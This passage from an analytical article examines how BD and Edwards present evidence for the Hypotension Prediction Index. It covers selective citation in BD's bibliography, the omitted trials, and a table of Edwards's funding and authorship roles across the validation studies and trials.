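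The registry's 2 minutes is a median, while the 28 minutes matches the mean in the FDA documents. The median for similar American patients without the index was 15 minutes in Bao and colleagues' later comparison.

The page also highlights HYPE and the hip-replacement trial, but it mentions the trial by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues only in the list of references. BD describes the 2020 comparison more modestly than Edwards did, saying that it showed "high predictive performance" but not that the index did better than other measurements.

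BD still makes the older claim in its *Clinical Evidence Bibliography*, which has a 2026 copyright date. It writes that the 2020 study showed "superior predictive ability" over commonly measured variables, and does not mention the erratum. A few entries later, BD contradicts this by summarising Mulder and colleagues' finding that the index and the current MAP have "interchangeable performance".

BD's bibliography includes the trial by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues. BD attributes the trial's result to "lack of use" of the index and adds that hypotension was halved when clinicians intervened. This latter finding comes from the non-randomised part of the trial, so it cannot show that ignored alarms were the reason for the trial's result. BD also reports that the index had a high AUC in the 2024 re-analysis by Davies and colleagues, but omits that MAP had a slightly higher AUC.

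BD's list omits HYT, the largest trial of the index. BD may not have updated the list, because none of its 47 entries is later than 2024 and the HYT results appeared in 2025. That would not explain the absence of the 2019 study by Ranucci and colleagues, which reported the lowest AUC of the early validation studies. But BD also left out Maheshwari and colleagues' favourable validation of the finger cuff, so not all the omitted studies were unfavourable.

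The pooled randomised trials support the companies' central claim, as they found less hypotension with the index on average. BD claims only this in its headline, not fewer kidney injuries or deaths. BD also argues that the software "doesn't just sound an alarm" but helps clinicians find the cause of the problem. This is a reasonable defence against the finding that a MAP alarm predicts equally well, because a MAP alarm doesn't help clinicians find the cause. But the case for the product then rests on the measurements on the second screen rather than the prediction, and clinicians could consult those measurements after a MAP alarm if the manufacturer made them available without the index.

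### Who paid for the evidence

Edwards paid for much of the research on the index, and its employees helped to write some of the most important papers.

| Study | Edwards's role | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hatib and colleagues, 2018 | Funding, five of eight authors | Accurate prediction |
| Davies and colleagues, 2020 | Two of five authors are inventors on Edwards patents | Index better than MAP, later withdrawn |
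| Schneck and colleagues | Funding | Less hypotension |
| HYPE | Funding | Less hypotension |
| Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues | Funding | No difference in hypotension |
| EU HYPROTECT | Funding, help with design, legal sponsor | Little hypotension, no control group |
| Davies and colleagues, 2024 | Five authors employed by Edwards, publication charge | Index and MAP about equal |
| HYT | None, but six investigators had received personal fees | No clear difference in kidney injury |

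Manufacturers have to supply the evidence for regulators, so a company's involvement is normal and does not make a result false. Two of the least favourable results in the table come from studies that Edwards supported. The company funded the trial that found no reduction in hypotension, and its employees helped publish the figures in which MAP scored slightly higher than the index. Readers could also identify the selection rule that inflated the accuracy because Hatib and colleagues described it in their paper.

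Sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask, so the evidence can favour a product even when the investigators have done nothing wrong. Edwards paid for comparisons with usual care, which could show that the index with a treatment protocol reduces hypotension. It had less reason to pay for a trial against a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg, because equal results would suggest that hospitals could get the same benefit without buying the sensors.

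Company authors can influence what a paper emphasises. The conclusion of the 2024 re-analysis omits the finding that mean arterial pressure (MAP) performed just as well as the index.

HYT is the strongest check on the sponsored research because Edwards neither funded nor analysed it. HYT measured kidney injury, whereas the earlier trials measured hypotension. Both sets of results could therefore be correct, and HYT's result does not show that sponsorship biased the earlier trials.
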